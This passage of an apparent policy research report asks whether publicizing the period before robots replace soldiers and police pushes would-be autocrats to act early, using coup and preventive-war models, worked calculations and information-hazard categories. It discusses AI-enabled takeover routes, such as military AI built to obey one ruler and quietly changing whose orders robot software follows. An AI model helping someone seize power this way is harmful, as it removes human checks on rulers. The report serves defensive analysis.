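# Does publicizing the period before robots can replace soldiers and police push would-be autocrats to act early?

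## Human enforcers, the period before robots could replace them, and what publicity might change

The pre-automation window ("the window") is the period between the arrival of AI that can direct a country's soldiers and police and the arrival of enough robots to replace them. During the window, a ruler who wants to take or keep power unlawfully still needs human help, and the helpers can refuse. That makes it a useful time to adopt safeguards, such as laws on who may command armed robots, and people who want safeguards have a reason to publicize it. But publicity also reaches would-be autocrats, and it might lead some of them to buy robots faster, remove officers they distrust or seize power sooner. Whether that danger outweighs the benefit of warning the people who could stop them is an open question.

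### Why rulers need people who can refuse

A ruler relies on enforcers, meaning soldiers, police and security officers, to arrest a judge, close a parliament or hold a capital city, and they can refuse. Even rare refusals can matter. In Manila in February 1986, marines did not fire on a crowd shielding rebel officers, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country within days. Most of the time, the possibility of refusal has a less visible effect, because a ruler guesses which orders the army would refuse and never gives them.

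Each soldier is also guessing what the other soldiers will do. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. An officer with a few sympathisers therefore has good reason to think that the rest will not follow.

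The study's larger argument is that AI could remove this check. Power today is spread across many people because rulers need personnel to use force, civil servants to run the administration and workers to run the economy. Rulers have to earn and keep these people's allegiance. But a developer could build AI systems that obey one person, and robots controlled by those systems could replace soldiers entirely. After that, refusal could protect people only if someone had deliberately trained the machines to refuse unlawful orders.

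Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect strong pressure to make military AI follow the law, and they don't assume it will be slavishly obedient by default. They worry that a head of state, who is often the formal commander of the armed forces, will push for obedience instead, perhaps during a war scare, and that officials will hesitate to field machines that second-guess commanders. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reach a similar conclusion about dictators, who now depend on supporters who can desert or overthrow them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in a passage quoted by Magee that the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be.

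Human refusal is an unreliable check. Enforcers have obeyed terrible orders many times, and rulers have long known how to choose people who are less likely to refuse. The 2026 forum essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the population they control. So a society that loses its human enforcers loses a chance of refusal, which varies a lot between countries.

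### When the window opens and closes

The period begins when AI can do the staff work of a security force: planning operations, sorting surveillance, drafting orders and tracking who has complied. It ends when a ruler has enough robots to manage without human enforcers. It is hard to say how many that is, but it could be far fewer than a whole army would need, since, as Forethought points out, past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

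When the window closes also depends on how willing the ruler is to kill. In the discussion under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one participant argued that a ruler whose robots can secure the mines needed to build more robots no longer has to convince the population of anything. Another replied that holding territory takes legitimacy, so no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or displace everyone nearby. A third thought the dispute came down to that willingness to kill, which seems right. Machines that kill are easier to build than machines that can search a flat, make an arrest and guard a ministry, so the window probably closes earlier for a more brutal ruler.

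The period before robots can replace soldiers and police is not safe either. AI without robots can already help a government with surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents, all of which Forethought lists as routes to an executive takeover. A ruler could use the same surveillance on soldiers and police, so their ability to refuse orders may weaken well before robots can replace them.

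Software will probably arrive before robots, mainly because copying a program is faster than building a machine. A company that has trained a model can run it on every suitable computer it owns, while a robot needs motors, batteries, a factory and somebody to repair it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a high-tech factory has a lead time of roughly one to three years, not counting permit delays. Tesla's Shanghai plant, at the fast extreme, took ten months to build. They also expect that humans would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots, so production would start gradually.

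How long the gap lasts depends heavily on how fast robot production compounds. In a toy calculation, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that automated factories can build copies of themselves in two years and that three quarters of them do so. The stock of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, and so doubles about every two and a half years. They also estimate that a robot doing the work of several human shifts might repay its price in under six months, in which case the number of robots could double within months. A state with 10,000 usable robots that wants a million needs between six and seven doublings, which would take more than sixteen years at the slower rate and a little over three at one doubling every six months.

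Dependence on foreign suppliers is another constraint. Chinese manufacturers made about 95% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, according to a Reuters investigation published as Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Dance Floor to War*, so most rulers elsewhere would be buying from China. Chinese manufacturers in turn rely on foreign AI processors and high-end actuators, the components that move a robot's joints, according to Cheung's (2025) testimony to a US congressional commission on China.

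After robots are delivered, an army still has to test them. The US military, for example, requires a legal review and realistic trials before it fields an autonomous weapon. The army then has to fit the robots into its command system, keep them charged, and protect their radio links from jamming and hacking. A ruler in a hurry could skip some of this, but the robots would then be more likely to fail when used.

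AI could shorten each of these steps by designing better robots and managing the people who assemble them. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to human-level AI but still win the industrial race that follows. If so, the window before robots can replace soldiers and police could be shortest where the checks on a ruler are already weakest. It seems possible that this window will last many years or almost no time, and the shorter it is, the weaker the argument for using it to adopt safeguards.

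### Military and police robots in late 2026

By the end of 2026 robots on the ground were carrying supplies, scouting and directing traffic. Very few did the work of an enforcer.

The largest use was in Ukraine, where ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times the January figure, according to Defence Ministry data (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The great majority were simple supply runs, and Ukraine had formed companies and battalions for the work in almost every brigade. Attacks without soldiers were also beginning. In one, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots, which Russian drones defeated (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

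Russia's experience suggests how a force behaves when its robots run out. Ukraine says that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses led Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). This count is doubtful because the Ukrainian General Staff's tally for the whole period since 2022 was 3,213.

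Humanoid robots matter more for policing, because buildings, doors and handcuffs are made for human bodies, but they are further behind. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, patents, studies and other documents for the article in Asharq Al-Awsat and found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational Chinese unit. The robots used a lot of energy and were unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Chinese military researchers had modelled six robots and ground troops assaulting a building, with equipment the researchers thought might be available in five to ten years. In the United States, the manufacturer Foundation planned to build 50,000 of its Phantom humanoids for the military by the end of 2027, NextGenDefense reported. The Phantoms that had reached Ukraine did only reconnaissance, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield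 Testing*.

Police robots had even less power. The Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 humanoids on traffic duty in May 2026 but left enforcement to human officers (Popa, 2026, *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*). Singapore plans to have humanoids working alongside its police and emergency officers by 2028 (Sun, 2026, *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*). American experience suggests that such schemes don't always last. NPR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) cites a count of at least 21 security-robot systems deployed across the country in a decade.

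China's national target was to have more than 10,000 humanoid robots in commercial use by the end of 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China targets 10,000 commercially deployed humanoid robots by end-2026*. By comparison, China's armed forces have about two million people on active duty.

Raw numbers can also mislead because a remotely operated robot still has a human enforcer, who sits somewhere safer. The Chinese arms maker Norinco offers its Fuxi humanoid with a system that lets a person control it from a distance. That person can refuse an order, although refusing may be harder for someone alone at a screen, under supervision, than for a soldier in a square with friends. A ruler escapes dependence on enforcers only if the robots act on their own or need so few operators that the ruler can handpick them all. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect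 themselves from their own AI*, Amodei's main concern about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

### What hurrying would look like

An aspirant is a ruler, official, officer or company head who would take or keep power unlawfully if the odds were good enough. Hurrying means buying robots, carrying out a purge or seizing power earlier than planned because the chance may soon be gone.

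Faster procurement is the easiest early step to disguise. Armies have ordinary military reasons to buy robots, and the war in Ukraine has given them more, so a rise in orders is poor evidence of a plot. Robots assigned to a palace guard, or command arrangements that bypass the general staff, would be stronger evidence. Forethought mentions that a head of state or senior officer could abuse procurement rules to build a personal guard.

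A purge is the removal or demotion of officers or officials because they might oppose the ruler. If robots are still years away, the ruler needs obedient human enforcers until then, which makes a purge attractive. But a purge can set off the revolt it was meant to prevent, and it removes experienced people. A ruler who is confident of getting robots soon might reasonably leave the generals in place and wait.

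Early seizures of power include both coups by officers and self-coups, in which a sitting leader unlawfully takes extra power. A president who will control the robots stands to gain when they can replace soldiers and police, but to lose when safeguards take effect. A general is in nearly the opposite position, because a general's influence comes from commanding people, and each batch of robots under the president's control reduces it. The same forecast could therefore lead a president to wait and a general to act early. Formal models of timing depend on this comparison between acting now and acting later.

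### Three effects of publicity

All of this could happen without publicity, because the technology is changing and rulers have advisers. This report is about the additional effect of publicity, which could work through three channels.

The *learning effect* occurs when an aspirant learns from public discussion about an opportunity they had overlooked or undervalued. For example, a president who thinks of robots as border equipment reads that a robot guard would never refuse an order, and asks for one. The effect can't apply to aspirants who already understand the opportunity. It also doesn't necessarily make them act sooner, because a president who learns that robots will remove the need for the army's consent has a reason to wait until the robots arrive.

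The *deadline effect* occurs when publicity leads an aspirant to expect safeguards soon, and so to act before they arrive. For example, a president who has understood the opportunity for years reads that parliament will probably restrict armed robots next spring, and orders them this winter. The aspirant only has to believe that the safeguards are coming and will work, and doesn't need any new insight about robots.

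The *deterrent effect* works through defenders, meaning anyone able to block a would-be autocrat, including legislators, judges, officers, civil servants, AI company staff, voters and foreign governments. Publicity makes defenders more watchful, which lowers the would-be autocrat's chance of success. For example, suppose a president requests two thousand robots for the palace guard. A legislator who has read about the period before robots can replace soldiers and police asks why the guard needs them, and the president withdraws the request.

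A single article can set off all three effects, and the balance between them depends a good deal on timing. If a campaign wins a promise of strict rules in three years, it creates a deadline immediately but protection only later. If the same campaign prompts auditors and legislators to start asking questions next week, deterrence comes first. The deadline effect is likely to be worst when the promised safeguards are credible but distant and there is little protection in the meantime.

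The effect of publicity also depends on how many would-be autocrats are planners and how many are opportunists. Forethought suggests that many people who could seize power would do so only if they happened to be in a position to succeed, so removing easy opportunities might prevent most attempts. This favours publicity, because safeguards need public support. But opportunists are also the people most likely to have overlooked an opportunity until somebody described it. Committed planners have less to learn from publicity, though they have more reason to track when safeguards might become law.

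### What there is to publicize

"Publicizing the window" can mean four quite different disclosures.

The most general point is that rulers will depend on human enforcers for some time after AI becomes very capable, and then perhaps they won't. A would-be autocrat with a competent defence staff gains little from hearing this. Voters and most legislators may gain a lot, since they have no staff whose job is to think about it.

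An estimate of when robots will be able to replace soldiers and police is more likely to help would-be autocrats as well as the people trying to stop them. Defenders need some date to decide whether a five-year legislative process is fast enough. Would-be autocrats can plan around the same date, which is most useful to a general who is losing influence. At present, anyone making an honest estimate can offer only a wide range of dates, which is less useful to both sides.

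Naming the missing safeguards helps defenders, because a parliament can hardly fill a gap that nobody has described. It also shows a would-be autocrat where resistance is weakest and which protections to block before they are adopted. Writers can't fully avoid this by recommending safeguards instead of listing the missing ones. For example, Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and any reader can infer that many countries have no such rule.

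Few defenders need to know how someone could evade safeguards. They are mostly auditors, engineers and security officials, who can receive the details privately. Publishing those details would do little to make voters more watchful and could greatly improve a would-be autocrat's chances. The case for openness is therefore strongest for the existence of the period before robots can replace human enforcers and weakest for methods of evasion, with the other two disclosures somewhere between.

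Private warnings cannot fully replace publicity, because the defenders include whole electorates, which cannot be warned confidentially. Would-be autocrats and defenders will read the same texts, and sometimes they are the same people. For example, a general may be the main obstacle to a president's self-coup but also someone who might stage a coup himself.

No one has directly tested whether publicizing this period pushes would-be autocrats to act early, and a test would be hard to design. Robots have not yet replaced any country's enforcers, so there are no completed cases to study. Publications about AI and coups become available in every country at about the same time, so there is no unexposed group of rulers for comparison. Seizures of power are rare, governments may buy robots for innocent reasons, and the few people whose reactions matter most would have strong reasons to lie in an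 interview.

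## Models of when a ruler or an officer gains by acting early

Even without direct evidence, models can help show what would-be autocrats would gain by acting early. Political scientists have modelled similar choices for decades, mostly to explain why states attack rivals that are growing stronger and why dictators purge their generals. None of these models is about robots, but they are useful here because publicity works largely by changing what people expect. In the models, a change in expectations about next year can alter what a ruler or an officer does today. Estimating how many real rulers would respond requires data.

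### The commitment problem

Preventive action means striking now because one expects to be weaker later. Fighting over a country damages it, so some peaceful division should leave both sides better off than a war would. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gave two reasons why rational states might fight anyway. Each side may hide how strong or determined it is, so they never find a division both would accept. Or they may find one but be unable to rely on it, because one side will later want more and nobody can force it to keep the agreement. This inability to make a believable promise is called the commitment problem.

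A declining state may attack a rising neighbour while it still can, even if neither has misjudged the other. The neighbour would like to prevent the war by promising not to exploit its future strength, but the promise isn't believable because both governments know the rising state will have reason to demand more once it is strong.

Fearon points out that the declining state may fear only the settlement it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army in roughly this way. Even if Russia never attacked, it could push harder in the Balkans, and Germany could not have put much trust in a Russian promise of restraint. Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear made them more willing to risk war.

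*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how large a shift in strength must be for the declining side to prefer fighting now. Suppose fighting destroys a fraction d of whatever is at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to go up by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight now whenever Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. The shift has to exceed 25 percentage points if a fight would destroy a fifth of the value, but a little over 5 points is enough if it would destroy a twentieth. A quick palace coup destroys much less than a civil war, so officers close to a ruler might act on small changes.

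Powell found the same mechanism in earlier models of coups, civil wars and politicians trying to protect a policy from their successors. In all of them, neither side can make a binding commitment, either side can use some kind of power to lock in a share, doing so is wasteful, and their relative strength is changing. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states competing to build superintelligent AI. The same conditions exist within a single country in the period before robots can replace soldiers and police.

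A president who is buying robots grows stronger relative to the army. The president may promise the generals that they will keep their budgets and influence, but they will be unable to enforce this once the robots work. The same president may be growing weaker relative to parliament, because safeguards are on the way. Parliament could offer a deal, perhaps immunity from prosecution in return for restraint, but a later parliament could revoke it. The deadline effect can therefore also involve a commitment problem, in which the president hurries partly because nobody can guarantee a tolerable life under the new rules.

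Fearon's argument also suggests that a rising side can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains. A president who really wanted robots only for border patrol could do something similar by giving the general staff or a court a veto over their use inside the country. The veto would reduce the president's power but provide some protection from a nervous army.

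How abruptly power changes also matters. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. The states never fight as long as each small transfer shifts the odds of winning only slightly. Fighting becomes possible when one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, shifts the odds all at once. In Powell's version, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the value that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. If this carries over to safeguards, a series of modest rules would give a ruler less reason to hurry than one law that ends the ruler's prospects on a single day. This is only an analogy, and modest rules have an obvious drawback, since they leave the ruler more freedom to act in the meantime.

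### When a ruler can afford a purge

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) models when a ruler can purge officers without being overthrown. Strong officers are the ones most able to answer a purge with a coup. In Uganda, for example, President Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him in 1971. Sudduth sees this risk as a problem for the common view that rulers purge out of fear, and are more eager to remove dangerous officers when a coup is more likely.

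The game has two players, a ruler and a group of officers, and each can see what the other does. It runs as follows:

1. In the first period, the ruler chooses the size of a purge, c. No purge means c = 0. Any purge costs the ruler k.
2. The officers see the purge and decide whether to launch a coup at once. It would succeed with probability p₁. If they launch one, the game ends.
3. In the second period, the ruler offers the officers a share of the country's resources, which are worth 1 in total.
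4. The officers accept the offer or launch a coup, which would now succeed with probability p₂/(1 + c). A purge of size 1 therefore halves their chance, and a purge of size 2 cuts it to a third.

Whoever wins a coup gets π, which is less than 1 because coups are destructive, and the loser gets nothing.

In the second period, a coup is worth πp₂/(1 + c) to the officers, so the ruler offers exactly that and they accept. In the first period, the officers compare that future offer with a coup now, which is worth πp₁. They will tolerate a purge as long as p₂/(1 + c) is at least p₁, so the largest purge they will tolerate is c = p₂/p₁ − 1. The ruler chooses that size, which saves him π(p₂ − p₁) in the second period. The purge is worthwhile if k is no greater than this saving.

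Sudduth's model implies that rulers purge officers when the officers are temporarily weak, and Sudduth then tested this idea on records of real dictators. Officers who expect to recover will tolerate a purge because a coup now would probably fail. Earlier work by the political scientist Milan Svolik had concluded that a ruler could weaken officers only in secret. In Svolik's model, officers never recover on their own, so they would always resist a scheme they could see. Sudduth allows officers' strength to change for reasons other than the ruler's actions, such as an economic crisis or a foreign threat, so an open purge can succeed.

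Sudduth did not write about AI. This report applies the model to safeguards and robots below, changing only the meaning of p₁ and p₂, which become the chances, now and later, that defenders of any kind, civilian or military, could remove the ruler.

Suppose π is 0.9, k is 0.05, and defenders could remove the ruler with probability 0.2 today and 0.4 later. The largest purge they will tolerate is then 0.4/0.2 − 1 = 1. The ruler gains 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 from a purge of that size and loses k = 0.05, so the ruler goes ahead.

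If publicity wins safeguards that will take effect later, such as legal protection for officers who refuse unlawful orders, and p₂ rises to 0.6, the tolerable purge doubles to 2 and the saving doubles to 0.36. This larger gain from acting early is the deadline effect. The promised safeguards also achieve nothing, because the larger purge cuts the defenders' later chance to 0.6/3 = 0.2, the same as after the smaller purge without the safeguards. Whenever the ruler purges, the defenders end up only as strong as they are today. That result depends partly on the assumption that a big purge does the ruler no more harm than a small one. If the harm grew with the size of the purge, the ruler might stop sooner and some of the promised protection would survive.

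Greater alertness today has the opposite effect. If p₁ rises to 0.4 while p₂ stays at 0.4, any purge would provoke immediate resistance, so the ruler doesn't attempt one. Even a rise to 0.35 is enough to deter a purge, because it would save the ruler only 0.045, less than the ruler would lose by carrying it out.

A real campaign would probably do some of both. If p₁ is 0.4 and p₂ is 0.6, the ruler still purges and saves 0.18, the same as with no publicity. But the purge is half the size (c = 0.5), and the defenders end up with a 0.4 chance of removing the ruler instead of 0.2. So publicity could help the defenders without changing the ruler's incentive to purge.

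Publicity in particular could raise p₁, because officers are guessing what their colleagues will do, and they all have reasons to hide what they think. Sudduth draws on research about mass protests, where a large turnout encourages people who had kept quiet by showing them how many others agree. Unlike a confidential memo to each officer, a televised hearing on who commands armed robots might have a similar effect, because each officer would know that the others had seen it.

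### Officers who expect robots to replace them

Robots could weaken the defenders in the second period instead of strengthening them. Suppose the defenders are officers with a 0.2 chance of removing the ruler today, and robots arriving next year will cut that chance to 0.1. A coup now is worth 0.18 to them, compared with 0.09 for waiting, so they attempt one now even if the ruler has purged nobody.

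The ruler loses from this too. If the ruler could credibly promise the officers 0.18 in the second period, they would have no reason to strike and the ruler would keep 0.82. Facing a coup, the ruler can expect only 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The coup destroys the other 0.1. Paying the officers in advance might solve the problem, and with these numbers an extra 0.09 would be enough. But Sudduth notes that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is large and rapid, and a ruler who has just spent heavily on robots may not have the money.

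Some evidence suggests that officers react to new rivals. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that when a ruler created a new security force, the odds of a coup attempt rose the following year. Rulers create these forces to counterbalance the army, and the forces do make coups less likely to succeed, mainly because they give some soldiers an incentive to resist the plotters. A robot guard would be a new force of this kind, and a reliable one would resist without needing an incentive, so officers might have even more reason to act before it was ready.

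Officers with good motives also pose this danger. A general who sincerely wants to protect the constitution and one who wants the presidency would both have their best chance this year, and either could cite the same articles about robots as justification.

Much also depends on Sudduth's assumption that a purge takes time to work. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey his replacement, and within 17 hours the army had taken the key state buildings and arrested Sharif. With enough armed robots already guarding the ministries, a ruler could complete a purge much faster. Dismissed officers would then have little time to respond, and even a high p₁ would no longer deter the ruler. This is a reason to settle who commands the robots before any are delivered.

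### Open and hidden preparation

A ruler can hardly hide the dismissal of an army chief, but might be able to hide preparations for using robots. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models how secrecy affects preventive war. In the model, a state chooses whether to invest in something that will make it stronger later, such as a nuclear weapons programme. Its rival gets a signal that may miss a real programme but never raises a false alarm, and then decides whether to attack.

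The commitment problem doesn't lead to war when the shift in power would come from a military investment that the rival can see. Kocher explains why in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. Military investments take time to pay off, so a rival that sees a dangerous programme can attack before the weapons are ready. Knowing this, the other state never starts one.

If a state can hide its investment in weapons, it may risk building them in the hope of finishing before its rivals find out. The rivals know this, and may attack without proof that it is arming. Debs and Monteiro give the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which turned out not to have a nuclear weapons programme. They also find that states are more likely to attack countries that aren't arming when preventive wars are more effective.

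Some made-up numbers show how much detection matters. Let the weapons be worth 0.4 to the state that builds them and cost it 0.1, and let a preventive war waste 0.2. These are the outcomes from the formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix:

| Share of programmes the rival detects | Chance that the state invests | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 0 | 0 | none |
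| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

Publishing every robot contract might not deter a would-be autocrat, because deterrence in this model comes from the threat of an attack, and defenders at home may have no equivalent. Debs and Monteiro find that when a preventive war would harm the rival more than the shift in power would, and the weapons are worth their price, the state invests openly and the rival lets it. A parliament is in the rival's position if its only options are an impeachment that would fail and a civil war, so it could know the robots were arriving and still do nothing.

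Some defenders have less drastic ways to strike first. A legislature can refuse to fund the robots, a court can suspend a contract, and a foreign government can stop deliveries. Because so many humanoid robots come from China, stopping deliveries may be a real constraint on rulers elsewhere. These measures work best early, when turning down a purchase is still routine politics. In a dictatorship, the army may be the only defender able to act, and it would have to do so through a coup.

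Defenders at home also differ from a rival state because they are many people, and most of them would prefer that somebody else take the risk. A judge who suspends the contract may lose a career, while the whole country benefits. So defenders might gain as a group from stopping a ruler even when no individual is willing to go first.

Even if every purchase were public, a president could hide what the robots were for. If the president wanted them only to clear mines, officers who launched a coup would be acting against a threat that did not exist, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003. The most important step might be changing whose orders the robots' software obeys, which an auditor who counts deliveries would not find.

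Publicity would help most if it taught defenders to check who commands the robots and who outside the palace may inspect their software, as well as how many there are. Better detection could also protect an innocent president from a mistaken coup. But in the discussion under Kocher's article, one participant cites the political scientist David Lake's objection that everyone in the Bush administration was convinced about Iraq, rather than uncertain. If officers are similarly sure that a president is plotting, more inspections may not change their minds.

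### What waiting, hurrying and striking now are worth

None of these models lets an aspirant choose among waiting for robots, buying them faster and seizing power now. A simple calculation can include all three options, though its numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose the aspirant values a successful seizure of power at 1, a failed one at −1, and never trying at 0. Once robots can replace human enforcers, an attempt would succeed with probability 0.9, so it would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But each year, safeguards have a chance h of closing this route for good. A plan to make the attempt in n years is therefore worth 0.8 × (1 − h)ⁿ today.

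Suppose h is 5% a year without publicity and 20% with it. The wait is usually five years, or three with faster procurement. The aspirant could instead strike immediately with human enforcers, with a 60% or 70% chance of success.

| Plan | Value without publicity (h = 0.05) | Value with publicity (h = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait five years for robots | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Buy faster and wait three years | 0.69 | 0.41 |
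| Strike now at 70% odds | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Strike now at 60% odds | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that about half of ordinary coup attempts succeed, as do more than four in five self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders. They add that leaders presumably try only when success looks likely, so a typical leader's odds are probably worse than these rates suggest.

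Buying faster adds 0.07 to the value of the plan without publicity and 0.15 with it. If the money spent and the suspicion aroused by buying faster subtract 0.10, the aspirant does it only when there is publicity.

But the warned aspirant is also much worse off, because the plan's value falls from 0.62 to 0.41, or to 0.31 after subtracting the penalty for hurrying. Since publicity can increase the reward for hurrying while making the aspirant worse off overall, a burst of robot orders after a campaign would not by itself show that the campaign had backfired.

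For everyone else, the aspirant's chance of success matters most. An unwarned aspirant who waits five years succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95⁵, or 0.70. A warned aspirant who hurries succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8³, or 0.46. With these numbers, publicity prevents roughly one takeover for every four aspirants, even though every warned aspirant hurries.

The learning effect could cancel this gain. Each person the publicity prompts to try also has a 0.46 chance of success. The gain disappears if publicity raises the number of people who try by about half, for example from ten to fifteen, since 0.70/0.46 is about 1.5.

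The gain also disappears if the warned aspirant strikes at once with a 70% chance of success, which puts the public back where it started. The aspirant would choose to do so because the immediate strike is worth 0.40, while a hurried robot purchase is worth 0.31 after its cost. At a 60% chance of success, the strike is worth only 0.20, and the aspirant prefers to buy robots faster. The switch comes at about 65%. The immediate deterrent effect is therefore very important, because most of the benefit survives if publicity also makes soldiers and judges alert enough to lower a strike's chance of success from 70% to 60%.

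### Assumptions that drive the result

The most important assumption is that publicity produces safeguards. If it raised their yearly chance, h, only to 10%, the aspirant would still hurry and would succeed with probability 0.66, so 6% more attempts would cancel the benefit. The outcome is worse if the aspirant overestimates the chance of safeguards. An aspirant who believes h is 20% when it is still 5% will buy faster and succeed with probability 0.77, compared with 0.70 without publicity. Loud campaigns that legislators ignore could easily have this effect.

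The calculation also spreads the arrival of safeguards evenly over the years, but real laws often have a start date, and the most dangerous date is one that an aspirant can just beat by hurrying. Suppose parliament passes a law that takes effect in four years, and nothing stands in the way before then. An aspirant who needs five years would be too late, but could still succeed with a plan that takes three. Buying faster is then worth 0.80 instead of 0.15, and the hurried plan succeeds 90% of the time, which is a far worse outcome than under silence. A law that takes effect in two years would stop both robot plans and leave only the immediate strike.

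Aspirants also differ in how bad they consider failure. For someone who would lose nothing by failing, an immediate strike with a 70% chance of success is worth 0.70, the same as waiting five years without publicity, so that person was already close to acting. For someone who regards failure as three times as bad as success is good, the same strike is worth −0.20, and publicity won't provoke an attempt. Severe and certain punishment for attempted coups therefore makes publicity safer.

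The calculation gives a value of 0 to an aspirant whose route closes, which assumes that a thwarted president could serve out the term and retire. If safeguards came with prosecutions for earlier misconduct, and this made closure worth −0.5, the reward for buying faster would rise from 0.15 to 0.24. An immediate strike would then be the best choice even at 60% odds. On this reasoning, safeguards that only limit what rulers can do in future are less likely to provoke early action than safeguards that also punish past misconduct, although there may be good reasons to prosecute anyway.

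Elections, illness and rivals can also end an aspirant's chances. If they do so in 10% of years regardless of publicity, buying faster adds 0.13 to the value of the unwarned aspirant's plan, which is enough to outweigh the downside. Insecure rulers may already be hurrying for these reasons, in which case publicity would speed them up less.

Another assumption is that robots bought in a hurry work as well as any others. If haste cut the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8, buying faster would add only about 0.04 to the value of the warned aspirant's plan and would no longer be worthwhile. Armies could therefore weaken the deadline effect by insisting on proper testing, which slows purchases.

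The comparison of success rates also leaves out how bad each takeover would be. A takeover after automation might be permanent, whereas one that happens now relies on human enforcers, who may later refuse orders or change sides. That would make an early attempt less harmful even at the same 70% odds, except that failed coups can be bloody and a ruler who seizes power now can still buy the robots later, without opposition in parliament.

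## Warnings that taught adversaries what to pursue

Publicity could do more harm than good if it gave enough new people the idea of seizing power. Nobody can count such people in advance, but in some cases an adversary seems to have learned what to pursue from someone else's warning, prohibition or sudden silence. Three of these cases come from the history of weapons, and retelling has made all of them neater. They can't show how often warnings backfire, because people remember the warnings that an adversary acted on and forget the ones that adversaries ignored. They are more useful for showing who learns something from which kinds of statement.

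### Kinds of information hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The research group Convergence Analysis, in its guide to the concept, stresses that the definition requires only a risk, so a text can be an information hazard even if no harm ever follows. Bostrom set out only to catalogue the ways information can hurt people, not to estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. So even if information about the period before robots can replace soldiers and police is an information hazard, that doesn't settle whether to publicize it.

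A *data hazard* is a risk from spreading specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An equivalent here would be a technical account of how to get around the controls on a particular army's robots.

An *idea hazard* can do harm without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. The equivalent idea about the window is that a ruler with enough obedient robots would no longer need the army's consent. This idea doesn't help anyone build a robot, but it could change what a ruler uses robots for.

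An *attention hazard* can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a public debate about which are worst narrows the search. Bostrom warns that the better defenders identify their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. A widely reported ranking of the missing safeguards against a robot-backed coup would carry this risk even if every item came from published law.

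A *signalling hazard* comes from what a statement reveals about the person who makes it. Bostrom's examples concern reputation, as when serious academics avoid a subject because it attracts cranks. The stakes could be higher under an ambitious president, because a colonel who testifies in favour of protecting soldiers who refuse unlawful orders also shows the president whom to remove first. If engineers at an AI company publish an alarmed estimate that robots could replace police within three years, readers may trust the date more than an outsider's because they assume the engineers have seen unreleased systems.

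Bostrom's longer list of information hazards includes the norm hazard, the risk that information weakens customs that last because people expect one another to keep them. Soldiers' loyalty to a constitution is partly such a custom. Publicity might weaken that loyalty if it dwells on how easily a ruler could bypass the army, or strengthen it if it covers soldiers' duty to refuse unlawful orders.

The learning effect works mainly through ideas and attention. Signals can also contribute to the deadline effect. For example, a president may learn from a parliamentary hearing that a law is coming, even if he learns nothing about robots.

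### What a text adds, and who decides to publish it

Under the counterfactual test, a text's danger depends on what it adds to what a would-be autocrat already knows or would soon find out. Suppose a president's defence planners would have described the window within two years anyway. An article published today then informs the president at most two years early. That head start matters little if useful robots are ten years away, but a great deal if a law restricting them takes effect in three years.

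The test applies to defenders too, and they will often have more to learn than adversaries do. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made this point in the preface to its 1970s study of chemical and biological warfare. It acknowledged that the study might spread dangerous knowledge, but argued that secrecy in such a field mostly keeps the public ignorant, because governments find things out for themselves.

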